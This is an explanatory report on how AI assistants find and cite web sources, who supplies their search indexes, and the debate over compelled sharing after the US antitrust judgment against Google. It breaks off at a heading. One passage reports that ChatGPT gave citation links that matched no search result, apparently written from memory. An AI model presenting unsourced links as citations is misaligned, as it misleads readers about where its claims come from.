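# Who should control the indexes, identifiers and citation formats that AI systems rely on

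## How an AI assistant finds and cites a source, and who owns each step

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large collection of writing to produce text. The collection stops at some date, and the model recalls it imperfectly. To answer a question about later events, or to give a source that a reader can check, the assistant has to look documents up in an index. An index is a store of documents, with data about each, that a search system searches instead of the live web. Companies fill their indexes by crawling, which means using programs to fetch web pages.

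Reference infrastructure includes indexes, document identifiers, resolvers that turn those identifiers into current addresses, and citation formats that set how a person or a machine points to a source. A few companies own the largest indexes. Google has about 90% of the search engine market and Microsoft's Bing about 4%, according to Negreiro, in *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Assistants also narrow what a reader sees. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, counted an average of 4.3 linked pages in an AI search answer, against 10.3 on a first page of results from Google or Bing. Whoever picks those pages has some power over what people learn, but the selection happens in several stages, often with different owners.

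### From a question to a citation

*Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, gives the example of a user asking when the American mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The first step is deciding whether to search. The model receives the question along with any standing instructions from the application's developer, then either answers from memory or requests a search. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for news, prices and other things that may have changed, and answers directly on established facts. By that rule Shannon's birth date should need no search, but the example assumes one. The model's maker sets the threshold for searching, and developers can shift it through their instructions or cap the number of searches, so these two parties determine which questions lead to a search. Products differ widely in how often they cite websites. Zhang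 and colleagues found that 82% of responses from the assistant Grok and 38% of those from Gemini cited none, perhaps because the models relied on memory or because the companies set a high bar for displaying links.

Next the model rewrites the question as a query. For Shannon it produced "claude shannon birth date", which kept the meaning of the question. Longer questions leave more room for changes. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a user asks about the latest drugs that target CCR8, a protein of interest in cancer research. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the results, send a narrower query about one drug candidate. It may also add details the user never typed, such as an approximate location or a remembered preference for vegan food. Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model issues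 several related queries at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds might become "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", which are likely to return different advice. The assistant's owner controls this wording and can even specify the source in advance. Olivier de Segonzac, co-founder of the digital-marketing consultancy Resoneo, reported in Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT’s retrieval stack* that by mid-August 2026 about 58% of ChatGPT's queries in its most thorough paid setting restricted the search to a particular website, which means the assistant chose where to look before any index ranked results.

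The query then goes to an index, along with any list of sites the developer wants to allow or exclude, and the index returns a list of candidate pages. The Shannon search returned Wikipedia's article, with its address, title, date of last update and encrypted text. The developer must send the encrypted text back to Anthropic unchanged if the conversation is to continue. The assistant's owner decides which index to call. The index's owner decides whom to serve and at what price, and has already decided which pages to crawl and how often to return to them. As Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* stresses, no later step can recover a page that the crawler never found. Anthropic charges developers $10 per 1,000 searches, and Google charges $14 per 1,000 after the first 5,000 each month, so developers have a reason to search less.

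Ranking puts the candidates in order. Search engines traditionally did this by matching words and by counting links between pages, and many still do in part. Newer systems compare meanings. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If f(q) is the vector for the query and f(x) the vector for a passage, the usual score is

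s(q, x) = f(q) · f(x) / (‖f(q)‖ ‖f(x)‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. A passage that opens "Claude Elwood Shannon (April 30, 1916" can therefore score well for "claude shannon birth date" without containing the word "birth" or "date". Comparing the query with every stored passage would take far too long, so the system follows links between neighbouring vectors and accepts a close approximation to the best matches.

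Microsoft ranks in roughly this way, using its own Harrier family of embedding models. Whoever trains such a model decides what counts as similar, and if the training blurs a distinction, such as between two people with the same name, the ranking will blur it too. The owner can also add preferences. For health questions, Microsoft places credible health sources above forums and blogs, according to its product page *Powering frontier AI labs, trusted by enterprises*.

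A ranked list of pages is still too much text, so a further step selects passages. Microsoft can cut pages into short units, each with a record of its origin, and send only the relevant ones. Recent versions of Claude write a small program that filters the results before the model reads them. Search Engine Land reported that when Resoneo examined ChatGPT's fast mode in July 2026, the model received only the page's title and a snippet of about 200 characters. The snippet was cut when the page was indexed and was the same whatever the user asked. In one case it was just a table of contents. A page can therefore rank first and still contribute nothing if whoever cuts the passages chooses an unhelpful one.

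In the grounding step, the model receives the selected text along with the question and writes an answer based on it. The model's maker has the main influence here, since training shapes how closely the model follows the passages and which one it follows when two disagree. The last step attaches citations to the finished text. Claude's answer said Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and its citation contained the address and title of the Wikipedia article and an excerpt of at most 150 characters. That excerpt includes the date but ends before any mention of Petoskey, so a reader has to open the page to check the birthplace. Google instead marks the character positions where each supported part of the answer begins and ends. The company behind the interface chooses what a citation contains, and the application's developer chooses how much of it to display.

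### Document, identifier, index and citation format

The Shannon example contains four things that people often confuse. The document is the Wikipedia article. Its identifier is the name that distinguishes it from other documents. Strictly speaking, an identifier stays the same when the document moves, so an ordinary web address is a poor one because it breaks when a site rearranges its pages. A DOI, a code that scholarly publishers assign to articles, works better because a resolver supplies the article's current address. The index is the store in which the search found the article. The citation format is the record of address, title and excerpt that Claude attached to its sentence.

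People who control a document have little control over where it appears. Wikipedia's editors can rewrite the article on Shannon, but they cannot make an index list it. OpenAI tells website owners that they must admit its crawler to be eligible for ChatGPT's search results, and that even then placement is not guaranteed. Edits may also take time to show, because ChatGPT keeps stored copies of pages it has fetched. Search Engine Land described copies still in use more than 90 days later.

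An index owner depends on documents that other people write and can withhold. A website can turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a file of instructions that the main companies promise to obey. Anthropic runs separate crawlers for training its models, for search and for fetching a page at a user's request, and a site can refuse each one separately. OpenAI also lets a site appear in search but opt out of training. The index owner may not control the citation either. A company that buys passages from Microsoft, for example, decides how to use and cite them.

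Identifiers are separate from indexes and citation formats. A DOI does not put an article into any index or oblige an assistant to print the DOI. An assistant's owner can also substitute its own link. One of Google's interfaces gives developers a link through Google's servers instead of the publisher's address, although the newer interface described above returns the publisher's address directly. The document and the index are the same in both, and only the format differs, which determines whose servers the reader passes through.

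An assistant can produce a correct-looking citation to a page that its index never supplied. Resoneo found links in ChatGPT's answers that matched no search result, mostly to the home pages of well-known sites. De Segonzac hypothesizes that the model wrote them from memory, but he could not establish how often this happens.

One company can own several of these steps. Google owns the index, the ranking, the model and the citation format behind its AI answers, but not most of the documents.

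### Who supplies the indexes

Google's arrangement is the simplest. Google tells website owners that AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and AI Mode, its conversational search, retrieve pages using the ordinary Search index and ranking systems. It offers developers the same search through Gemini. Google has also supplied at least one large competitor. *Wholesaling of Search Indexes* (2025), a paper from the News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, quotes a 2024 email in which OpenAI said that Google provided search features for Meta's chatbots. The email was an exhibit in the US antitrust case. The terms of that supply, and whether it continues, are not public.

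Microsoft sells access to the web through Web IQ, a service for AI systems that it announced in June 2026 and made broadly available in November. The service uses Bing's crawling and indexing. Microsoft says Web IQ powers its own assistant, Copilot, as well as ChatGPT. It also claims that its grounding layer serves most of the world's major assistants, but does not list them all.

ChatGPT's search providers are the hardest to identify. OpenAI's 2024 launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, referred to third-party search providers and content from partner publishers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, which covers company and university accounts, names Bing. For other accounts, OpenAI refers to "other search providers" and has not disclosed what share of results comes from each.

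Outsiders have tried to work out where ChatGPT's search results come from. Until July 21, 2026, the data that ChatGPT sent to a user's browser included a label for the source of each search result, and Resoneo collected 88,000 of these results. One label, "labrador", belonged to OpenAI's own index. Others belonged to services that scrape Google by running automated searches and copying the results. OpenAI had documented none of the labels, which then disappeared overnight. Peec, a company that sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, reported similar findings in September. Its *ChatGPT search result providers* lists OpenAI's index and at least eight outside suppliers, including Web IQ. One of Peec's executives also picked a website that had no search traffic and asked only ChatGPT about it on chosen days. Google's reporting tool recorded a spike in the site's traffic on those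 days.

Both firms sell advice or tools for visibility in search, and inferences from labels and formatting can be wrong. Still, the traffic test is hard to explain unless ChatGPT's queries were reaching Google somehow. The findings can also be reconciled with Microsoft's statement. Resoneo showed that Bing does not feed the labrador index, since only 1.5% of labrador's pages appeared among Bing's top 20 results for the same queries. Microsoft could still supply other parts of ChatGPT, and Peec saw Bing mainly in Deep Research, a mode that spends longer on a question and writes a report.

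Anthropic's search documentation does not name an index, so the evidence comes from its list of outside companies that process customer data. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, noticed that Brave Search had been added to the list in March 2025, then found that Claude's ten results for "Interesting pelican facts" exactly matched Brave's. A copy of the list archived by ConductAtlas (2026) shows Brave still there in July 2026, with a second company, TurboPuffer, also listed under web search. TurboPuffer makes a database for searching text and vectors, but as Xponent21's *What is turbopuffer?* points out, nothing Anthropic has published settles what it does for Claude. Anthropic also has a crawler that indexes pages for search, so it may be building its own index. Anthropic has not disclosed how the work is divided among Brave, TurboPuffer and the crawler.

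Perplexity, whose main product is an AI search engine, brought its search in-house in April 2025. According to The AI Engineer's *How Perplexity Built Their Search Engine*, Perplexity combines its own crawler with licensed ones and describes the resulting index as covering hundreds of billions of pages. The account does not identify the licensed crawlers. A month before the move, Brave had listed Perplexity, the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, and the search company You.com among its customers in a court filing that News/Media Alliance cites. Brave is the most prominent independent supplier. It runs a search engine alongside its web browser and sells the results to developers who have no index.

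Many assistants therefore rely on a few indexes, and some depend on a competitor. Microsoft supplies ChatGPT but also competes with it through Copilot. If the outside investigations are right, ChatGPT also relies on Google, which competes with it through Gemini. Such a supplier could raise its price or withdraw its service, and users could not easily tell why the assistant's answers had changed.

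### Two powers and five views

Owners of reference infrastructure have two powers that matter for the argument over control. The first is gatekeeping, or deciding who may use the infrastructure or appear in it. Microsoft, for example, makes access to Web IQ conditional on a customer's intended use and history with Azure, its cloud service. Some gatekeeping is useful, since an index that admitted everything would fill with spam.

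Distortion is changing what is found or cited for reasons other than its merit. Resoneo's tests from August 2026 offer a probable example. Free and paying users of ChatGPT's slower reasoning modes got about the same number of sources, but 75% of the free users' results came from OpenAI's own index, while 75% of the paying users' results came from scraped Google pages. De Segonzac attributes the difference to cost, because OpenAI has to pay for the scraping. If that is correct, a page can drop out of a free user's answer for reasons unrelated to the page. Microsoft's preference for credible health sources also changes what people find, but it is a judgment of merit, whether or not one agrees with it.

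From outside, a judgment about a source's reliability can look the same as a commercial decision. In August 2026 the monitoring firm Promptwatch reported that ChatGPT had become much less likely to use the discussion site Reddit in its searches. Willison (2026) looked for a change in ChatGPT's instructions that would explain the drop and could not find one. OpenAI may have judged Reddit unreliable or may have had a commercial reason, and the drop alone does not show which.

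There are five views on who should hold these powers. Some would leave indexes to competing private owners, and expect customers to abandon any owner who shuts them out or skews the results. Others accept private ownership but want courts or regulators to make dominant companies share their indexes and data with rivals. Supporters of public provision want the bodies that issue documents, such as courts and legislatures, to assign the references too, and some also want public money to fund an open index. Others want the organisations that depend on an identifier system to govern it together through a member-run registry, as many scholarly publishers do with the DOI. Many publishers think those who produce the sources should decide which indexes and assistants may include their work, and on what terms.

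## The case for leaving indexes to competing private owners

Supporters of private ownership think a company that pays to build an index should decide who may use it and on what terms. They expect competition to restrain the owner, because an owner who overcharges or skews results gives others a reason to build an alternative.

Much of the recent argument comes from one lawsuit. After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered it to share some data and supply results to competitors to "pry open" the market. Google responded in May 2026 with its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, supported the appeal. Coniglio (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a similar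 case against European rules in *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data*. The U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21, before the appeals court had scheduled oral argument.

### Investment and copying

An index is expensive to build and cheap to copy. PPC Land (2026), in its account of the appeal, cites a finding that Google's technical infrastructure for the index alone cost "billions of dollars". If an index costs F to build and c to copy, an owner legally required to supply n rivals at cost collects nc, which covers the copying but none of F. A company that expected this would build a smaller index, or none. Coniglio makes this objection to the European Commission's proposed price, which is the extra cost of supplying the data plus a reasonable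 return, because in his view it ignores the fixed investment that produced the data.

Rivals would also have less reason to invest. A search company that can get Google's data cheaply may not bother to crawl the web itself. Mulholland (2026), writing on Google's behalf in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, warns that sharing would discourage competitors from building their own products. Google's lawyers call the likely result "ersatz competition", in which other companies simply copy Google.

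How much this matters depends on what the owner has to hand over. A rival that receives index data once still has a reason to invest, because its copy will go out of date unless it does its own crawling, but a rival with a daily feed has much less reason to. Coniglio notes that the American court allowed a cost-based price partly because recipients would get a single, finite dataset, and he objects more strongly to the continuing supply that the Commission proposed.

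Google's other argument about investment is that it earned its lead lawfully. It handled 80% of American search queries in 2009, well before the conduct at issue, and 89.2% in 2020. Microsoft offered Apple all the advertising revenue from searches in Apple's Safari browser if Apple made Bing the default. Apple refused, and one of its executives testified that there was "no price" at which Bing would have paid better, because users would have gone back to Google. When Mozilla switched its Firefox browser to Yahoo in 2014, search volumes fell as users went to Google, and Mozilla eventually switched back.

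Google therefore concludes that the court should have measured how much of its market share came from the illegal contracts before ordering it to help rivals. Its lawyers point out that a court 80% confident that the contracts captured 5% of the market should order something different from a court 80% confident that they captured 45%. The trial judge thought this measurement was unrealistic because it would require working out how Google and its rivals would have evolved over more than ten years. He treated scale as a "significant fruit" of the violation, and the Washington Legal Foundation complains that he never calculated how much of Google's scale came from it.

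The Firefox episode shows that many people will abandon a default they dislike. It is weaker evidence of what would happen without the contracts, because Firefox users were comparing the search engines as they stood in 2014, after Google had spent years learning from far more queries than Yahoo or Bing. Neither side has a good way to measure how much a decade of extra queries would have improved a rival.

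### Courts and the duty to deal

American law generally lets a company, even a monopolist, choose its customers. The leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A telecommunications statute required Verizon, a telephone company, to share its network with rivals. A law firm that bought telephone service from one of those rivals sued Verizon under antitrust law for serving the rival badly. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that forced sharing "may lessen the incentive for the monopolist, the rival, or both to invest". It also requires judges to set prices and other terms, which they do badly, and it brings competitors into negotiations that could lead to collusion.

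The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains and had stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The earlier dealings mattered because they suggested that cooperation had been profitable and gave a court some terms to go by. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that nothing comparable exists for Google's index, which Google never voluntarily opened to rivals, so the judge would be "centrally planning on a rather blank slate". A technical committee would supervise the arrangement for six years.

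That argument works better for raw index data than for search results. Google supplies search results to other companies, apparently including Meta, and a court can use those contracts for comparison when setting a price. Coniglio reports that the trial judge made the same distinction, finding no ordinary commercial terms on which to price the data but choosing market value over cost as the basis for pricing search results.

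*Trinko* was also about when a refusal to deal is illegal. Google lost over its distribution contracts instead, and the sharing order is a remedy for that violation. The Washington Legal Foundation acknowledges that nobody brought a duty-to-deal claim against Google, but argues that courts should be just as cautious about remedies, because otherwise they could impose indirectly what the law would not let them impose directly. That would be a fair worry if courts could attach any remedy to any violation.

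 Appeals courts do require a link between the two, and the dispute is over how strong that link has to be.

The objection to judges setting prices is also weaker against a legislature. Verizon's duty to share came from a statute, and *Trinko* left it in place. Coniglio separately objects to regulators, arguing that detailed rules on data, frequency and price would turn search into a public utility.

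### Chatbots as evidence of open entry

Google's lawyers say that AI chatbots did not exist at the time of the disputed conduct and succeeded without Google's help. They quote the trial judge's finding that the field is "highly competitive" and note his observation that OpenAI had reported a share of about 85%. Coniglio calls this "leapfrog" competition, in which a newcomer replaces the leader's product with a different kind of product. He cites a 2025 statement by OpenAI's finance chief that the company's share of search had risen from about 6% to 12% in six months.

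He then argues that if chatbots compete closely with search engines, search is open to entry and needs no special regulation. If they do not, he says, rules written for search engines should not entitle chatbot makers to Google's data.

The dilemma overlooks the possibility that a chatbot can compete with Google for users while depending on Google, or another large owner, for its index. ChatGPT's success shows that a newcomer can win an audience, but it is weaker evidence that one can build an index. Entry could also get harder. According to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), Google is using payments for default placement to dominate AI as it dominated search. The group, which wants those payments banned, estimates that Google pays Apple $20 billion a year to protect its position in search.

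### Privacy and trade secrets

Click-and-query data, the records of what people searched for and clicked, can identify someone even without a name attached. Coniglio repeats the trial judge's example of a person in a small town who searches for a rare health condition. One safeguard, k-anonymity, here means releasing a query only if at least k people have made it. This removes rare queries, and much of the data's value with them. Coniglio notes that Google's filters under European law removed 99% of queries, although Google designed those filters and had little reason to make the data useful. He also fears that Google could breach privacy law by sharing too much and competition law by sharing too little.

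In a filing before the final judgment, Google (2025) argued that companies that received its index and user data should not be free to sell it or pass it on, because that would endanger users' privacy and security. A contract can forbid resale, but Google would have to trust those companies to comply.

The privacy objection is much weaker against sharing a list of public web pages, where the objection is about trade secrets instead. The Washington Legal Foundation describes the data attached to Google's index as proprietary, and compares the order with demands in the Microsoft antitrust case of the early 2000s, when the appeals court refused to order disclosures that would have let rivals "clone" Windows. The comparison is strongest for data that reveals Google's own judgments about pages, and weak for a bare web address, which anyone with a crawler could find.

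### Microsoft withdraws the Bing Search APIs

The main objection to private ownership is that an owner can withdraw access or change its price, and customers who have built products on the index have to accept it. Microsoft provided an example in 2025. For years it had sold Bing's results through APIs, which let one company's software request data from another's. Small search engines and AI developers could buy ranked results and, within Microsoft's terms, rerank and display them as they liked.

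On May 12, 2025, Microsoft announced that it would close its Bing Search APIs. Microsoft's *Bing Search API retirement* gives the closing date as August 11 and states that existing customers would lose the service completely. However, Windows Report's *Microsoft will retire Bing Search APIs on August 11, 2026*, whose headline has the wrong year, cites a Wired report that DuckDuckGo and other large customers would keep their access.

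Microsoft directed the rest to Grounding with Bing Search, in which a language model inside Microsoft's Azure cloud reads the search results and the developer receives the model's answer with links. The old service had given developers the results themselves. PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025) reports that the replacement cost $35 per 1,000 requests, before any charge for the Azure service it required, compared with $6, $15 and $25 for three of the old tiers.

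Microsoft has since cut the price to $14, according to its *Grounding with Bing*. That is lower than the prices of two of the old tiers but more than twice the price of the cheapest. It is also close to what Google and Anthropic charge, so competition may well have helped bring the price down.

The other conditions are harder to avoid by switching suppliers. Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) grants a revocable licence and allows the company to limit how often customers call the service. Customers may not resell the output, train an AI model on it or show advertising from anyone but Microsoft. They must display the citations exactly as Microsoft supplies them, including a link to Bing's results page. They may not use the service to build a competing database, or crawl the web from the links it returns. A start-up therefore cannot use the Bing results it buys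 to build its own index, which would be a natural way to become independent.

Some customers are intermediaries. Tavily sells search to developers of AI agents but does not own the index its product uses, as Sacra's *Bing API Deprecation Impacts Tavily* explains. When a large supplier leaves, Tavily has to find another source or negotiate new terms without disrupting its own customers.

### Google sues a company that copies its results

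A company that cannot buy an index owner's search results on acceptable terms may take them. SerpApi, a Texas company with about 42 employees, sends automated searches to Google and sells the results. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) lists Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity among SerpApi's customers.

In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which sends a small test to unfamiliar browsers. Ordinary browsers pass without the user noticing, but most automated systems fail. Google alleges that SerpApi soon found ways around the test, partly by sharing one browser's approval with others that had not taken it. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law against breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. PPC Land reported that Google sought between $200 and $2,500 for each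 violation, which could have far exceeded SerpApi's revenue given its volume of searches.

PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's complaint against SerpApi on July 20, 2026. She permanently rejected the part of the case about results pages that contain no copyrighted material, because SearchGuard is not protecting a copyrighted work on those pages. For pages that show licensed pictures in an information panel, Google had to show that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. It had not described its licences in enough detail, but she let it try again on that narrower claim. She also rejected several of SerpApi's defences, including its argument that it had not circumvented anything.

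The second version of Google's complaint relied on agreements with Reddit and two unnamed companies, and on Google's own privacy policy. In its motion to dismiss, SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had not produced the text of any of the three agreements, and that one of Google's two example pictures, a 1921 photograph of Babe Ruth, was in the public domain. The judge dismissed this version on November 9. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, reports that she gave Google until November 30 to amend the complaint once more, or the case would end for good.

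She has not ruled that scraping is lawful, as Schwartz stresses, and a better-documented claim might succeed. Reddit is suing SerpApi in New York over Reddit posts that appear in Google's results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court found it plausible that Reddit had authorised Google to use SearchGuard, because Reddit had described its agreements in more detail.

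Google has other ways to make copying expensive. In September 2025 it removed a setting that returned 100 results at once, so scrapers needed ten requests instead of one. Semrush, which sells search-marketing tools, said its costs for full results rose tenfold. A business that depends on scraping faces the same risk as Bing's former customers did, but has no contract or notice period.

### New suppliers and new indexes

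Defenders of private ownership can reply that Bing's customers had other suppliers. Brave and Exa, a start-up that sells search to AI developers, crawl the web and maintain their own indexes, as does Mojeek, a small British search engine. You.com also sells search to developers, but Brave has named it as a customer, so at least some of its results have come from Brave's index. SerpApi resells Google's results, and Tavily depends on other companies' indexes. A developer who buys from several of these sellers may still be relying on one index.

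Compelled sharing could hurt companies that crawl the web themselves and sell search results, such as Brave and Exa. If a court made Google's results available cheaply, developers would have less reason to pay these companies, and investors would have less reason to fund the next crawler. The investment argument is most persuasive here because the companies at risk are the independent suppliers that sharing is supposed to encourage. The risk is smaller if Google may charge market rates.

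AI assistant makers are also building their own search systems. Perplexity and OpenAI have their own indexes, and Anthropic runs a search crawler. But OpenAI, which can afford to build an index if any newcomer can, was apparently still buying copies of Google's results to serve its paying users.

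## The case for compelled sharing: the US judgment against Google

If a company with OpenAI's money still relies on copies of Google's results, competition alone may not restrain the owner of the leading index. Supporters of compelled sharing would keep that index privately owned but require its owner to supply rivals. Their main American example is the antitrust case against Google, in which a judge found that Google had used illegal contracts to keep rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve.

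### How default contracts kept queries from rivals

Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024 and restated his reasoning a year later in his remedies decision, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025). Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default, the one people get unless they change a setting. In 2021 it paid them more than $26 billion. About half of all US queries came through the defaults it paid for. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome, Google's own browser, that people had downloaded themselves, which left about 30% for rivals to compete for.

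Search queries give Google useful data as well as advertising revenue. If most people who search for an obscure phrase skip the first result and click the fourth, their clicks are evidence that the fourth is better. Google uses such data at every stage, from deciding what to crawl to ranking the results. Better results attract more users, who bring in more data and more advertising revenue, and the revenue pays for the next round of default contracts.

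Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Its queries were also much more varied. In a one-week sample of 3.7 million different phrases searched on Google or Bing, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing, so for most of the phrases Bing had no clicks that week to learn from.

Mehta attributed Google's lead partly to its engineers and business decisions, and noted that Microsoft had been slow to move into mobile search. He thought the contracts had also contributed significantly to maintaining the monopoly, which justified making Google share data but not making it sell Chrome. This argument is narrower than the claim that a dominant index is too important for its owner to withhold. It would not help a rival that wanted data from an owner who had broken no law.

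### Why the remedy covers AI products

No witness at the first trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Google argued that the remedy should exclude chatbots because they lay outside the markets it had monopolised. Mehta disagreed, because people were using chatbots to find information they had previously looked for with a search engine, and Google was adding AI answers to its own search pages. He did not want Google to repeat with AI products what it had done with search. He had a precedent in the Microsoft case, where the remedy covered newer technologies that could do a similar job to those Microsoft had suppressed.

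The two sides then disagreed about which products to include. The plaintiffs, who were the Justice Department and a large group of states, proposed including any product that uses generative AI, which would have covered features of Google Photos and Gmail. Google proposed several narrower categories. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed on December 5, covers a generative AI product if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. That definition clearly includes ChatGPT and Claude, but probably not an assistant that answers only questions about tax law, although such an assistant also needs an index.

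### Who can ask for Google's data

Only a "qualified competitor" can claim anything from Google. To qualify, a company must meet data-security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to American national security. It must also show that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for search engines or search text advertisements. The judge deliberately added "or with", which allows OpenAI, for instance, to qualify by competing with Google's search engine through ChatGPT, without launching a conventional search engine. A university that wanted the data for a public research index would probably not qualify, because it would have no plan to compete in those markets.

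The plaintiffs decide who qualifies, after consulting a committee of experts, and each company has to apply again every year. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the judgment, explains the yearly recertification. Google feared that a company would present a convincing plan, collect the data and then abandon the plan, or sell Google's results under another name. The plaintiffs called recertification red tape and preferred to audit companies that aroused suspicion. Mehta sided with Google because the damage might be done before anyone had reason to audit.

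He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble with recertification. Microsoft already owns the second-largest index and sells access to it, so the remedy could strengthen Microsoft as well as newcomers.

### What Google has to share

Secondary accounts disagree about what the judgment requires. These are the terms in the *Final Judgment* itself:

| | Index data | User data | Search results |
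|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival receives | Page addresses with a few facts about each page | Click and query records behind two ranking systems | Ranked web results and some extra features |
| When | Within 30 days of certification | At least twice | Live, under a five-year licence |
| Price | Marginal cost | Marginal cost | No worse than any other customer's |
| Main limit | No page text or popularity scores | Privacy filtering comes first | 40% of the rival's US queries in the first year, then less |

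The index data includes an identifying number for each document, a note of which documents Google treats as duplicates, and a list matching each number to a web address. For each document, Google must also give the time it first saw the address, the time it last crawled the page, a spam score and a flag for the type of device. The judgment leaves out Google's separate indexes, such as those for images and video. Mehta also excluded the Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things, because Google had not derived it directly from user data, so it was not a gain from the illegal contracts.

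The disagreement over how often Google must supply index data arises because Mehta's September 2025 opinion and his final judgment differ. In the opinion, he wrote that rivals would receive a "one-time snapshot" at about the time of their certification. Google's draft of the judgment included the words "on a one-time basis", but the final text omits them and sets only the 30-day deadline. Mehta also stressed that his judgment, not his opinions, binds Google. A rival could therefore argue that yearly recertification entitles it to a fresh copy. A single delivery is still the more natural reading, because Mehta had refused the plaintiffs' request for periodic updates and the judgment sets no schedule for them.

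The user data comes from two Google systems. One, Glue, is a huge log of queries, the results Google returned and what users did next. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief, in Google Search Antitrust*, the shared data includes what users click and how long they hover over links. The other, RankEmbed, is a model that can match a query to a suitable page even when the two use different words. Google trained it on part of 70 days of search logs and on scores from human raters. Rivals will get the log data but not the scores or the model.

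Because training data goes stale, Google must provide user data at least twice. The court will decide how many times, based partly on how useful the data remains after privacy filtering. The plaintiffs choose the privacy safeguards with the committee's advice, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. Mehta refused to include the data Google uses to train its Gemini models because he saw little evidence that this data gave Google's AI products an advantage.

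For both kinds of data, a rival pays only the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of supplying its copy. Under the licence, it may not sell or share the data without permission from the committee or the court, and it may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertisements or an AI product. The plaintiffs worried that "serving" people would not include improving an algorithm, but the *Memorandum Opinion* confirms that it does. The judge also removed a restriction to users in the United States after Google's lawyer could not say how a company with one worldwide system would comply.

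A rival can still sell its own search results, even if Google's data helped improve them. If Brave qualified, for example, it could use the click data to improve its ranking and keep selling results to AI developers, so some of the benefit would reach companies that had never qualified.

### The Knight-Georgetown criticism

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that the index data will save rivals little, because obtaining the addresses is not the main expense. Google's advantage is in choosing which pages to crawl, then crawling and indexing them. It receives far more evidence than anyone else about which pages matter and which have recently changed. The institute points out that Microsoft has organised an industry scheme in which websites report their own changes, probably because Bing gets too few such signals. The shared data omits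 popularity and freshness signals, so the only signal left for rivals is the time of Google's last crawl. Tech Policy Press' *US Courts Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay* likewise expects one-time access to spare rivals some costs but do little for competition.

The final list of fields is slightly better than that. A new crawler can use the spam scores and duplicate markings to identify pages it can skip. The time of the last crawl also gives some indication of a page's quality and popularity, because Google uses signals of both to decide how often to return to it.

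If Google crawls a page every T days, the time since the last crawl on the day of the snapshot could be anything from 0 to T, with an average of T/2. The last crawl date of a single page is a poor clue to its schedule. A page last crawled 60 days ago cannot be on a daily schedule, but one crawled this morning could be on a daily or quarterly schedule. If a website has thousands of pages on similar schedules and the average gap is 10 days, however, Google probably returns to them about every 20 days. A rival could use that estimate to plan its own crawling of the site, though it would not learn which pages people found useful, and the estimate would become outdated.

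Mehta accepted that rivals would still have to build crawlers, fetch the pages and process them. He considered this a strength of the remedy because Google would keep the products of its own engineering. The list was meant to help with what witnesses called the "80-20 problem". A well-funded newcomer can build an index that answers 80% of queries fairly soon, but the remaining 20% depend on obscure pages that are hard to find. Google's list would show where those pages are. Mehta agreed with Google's own lawyer that even one disclosure "will reveal what Google thinks is important and relevant". He thought more disclosures would go beyond repairing the harm from the contracts.

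He also noted that Google had once given comparable data to Yahoo Japan, which it supplies with search results. This weakens the Washington Legal Foundation's argument that the court had no earlier dealings to guide it, at least on what to share.

The judge's answer is persuasive for old and obscure pages. The manual for a discontinued water pump may stay at the same address for years, so a rival that learns the address once can keep using it. The answer is much less persuasive for pages that appear or change after the snapshot, which matter especially to AI assistants because they search mostly for recent information.

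The user data makes up for some of what the index data lacks. A rival could count the clicks in Glue to work out which pages are popular, so the institute's criticism is stronger against the snapshot than against the whole remedy. But Google may have to supply those clicks only twice, and privacy filtering could remove many of the rare queries where a rival most needs help.

MLex's *US judge slammed by institute for 'hollow approach' in Google search remedy* (2025) summarises the institute's wider complaint that the problems in search reinforce one another. Rivals need both better data and a way to reach users, and the institute thinks the judge provided too little of either.

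### Supplying live results
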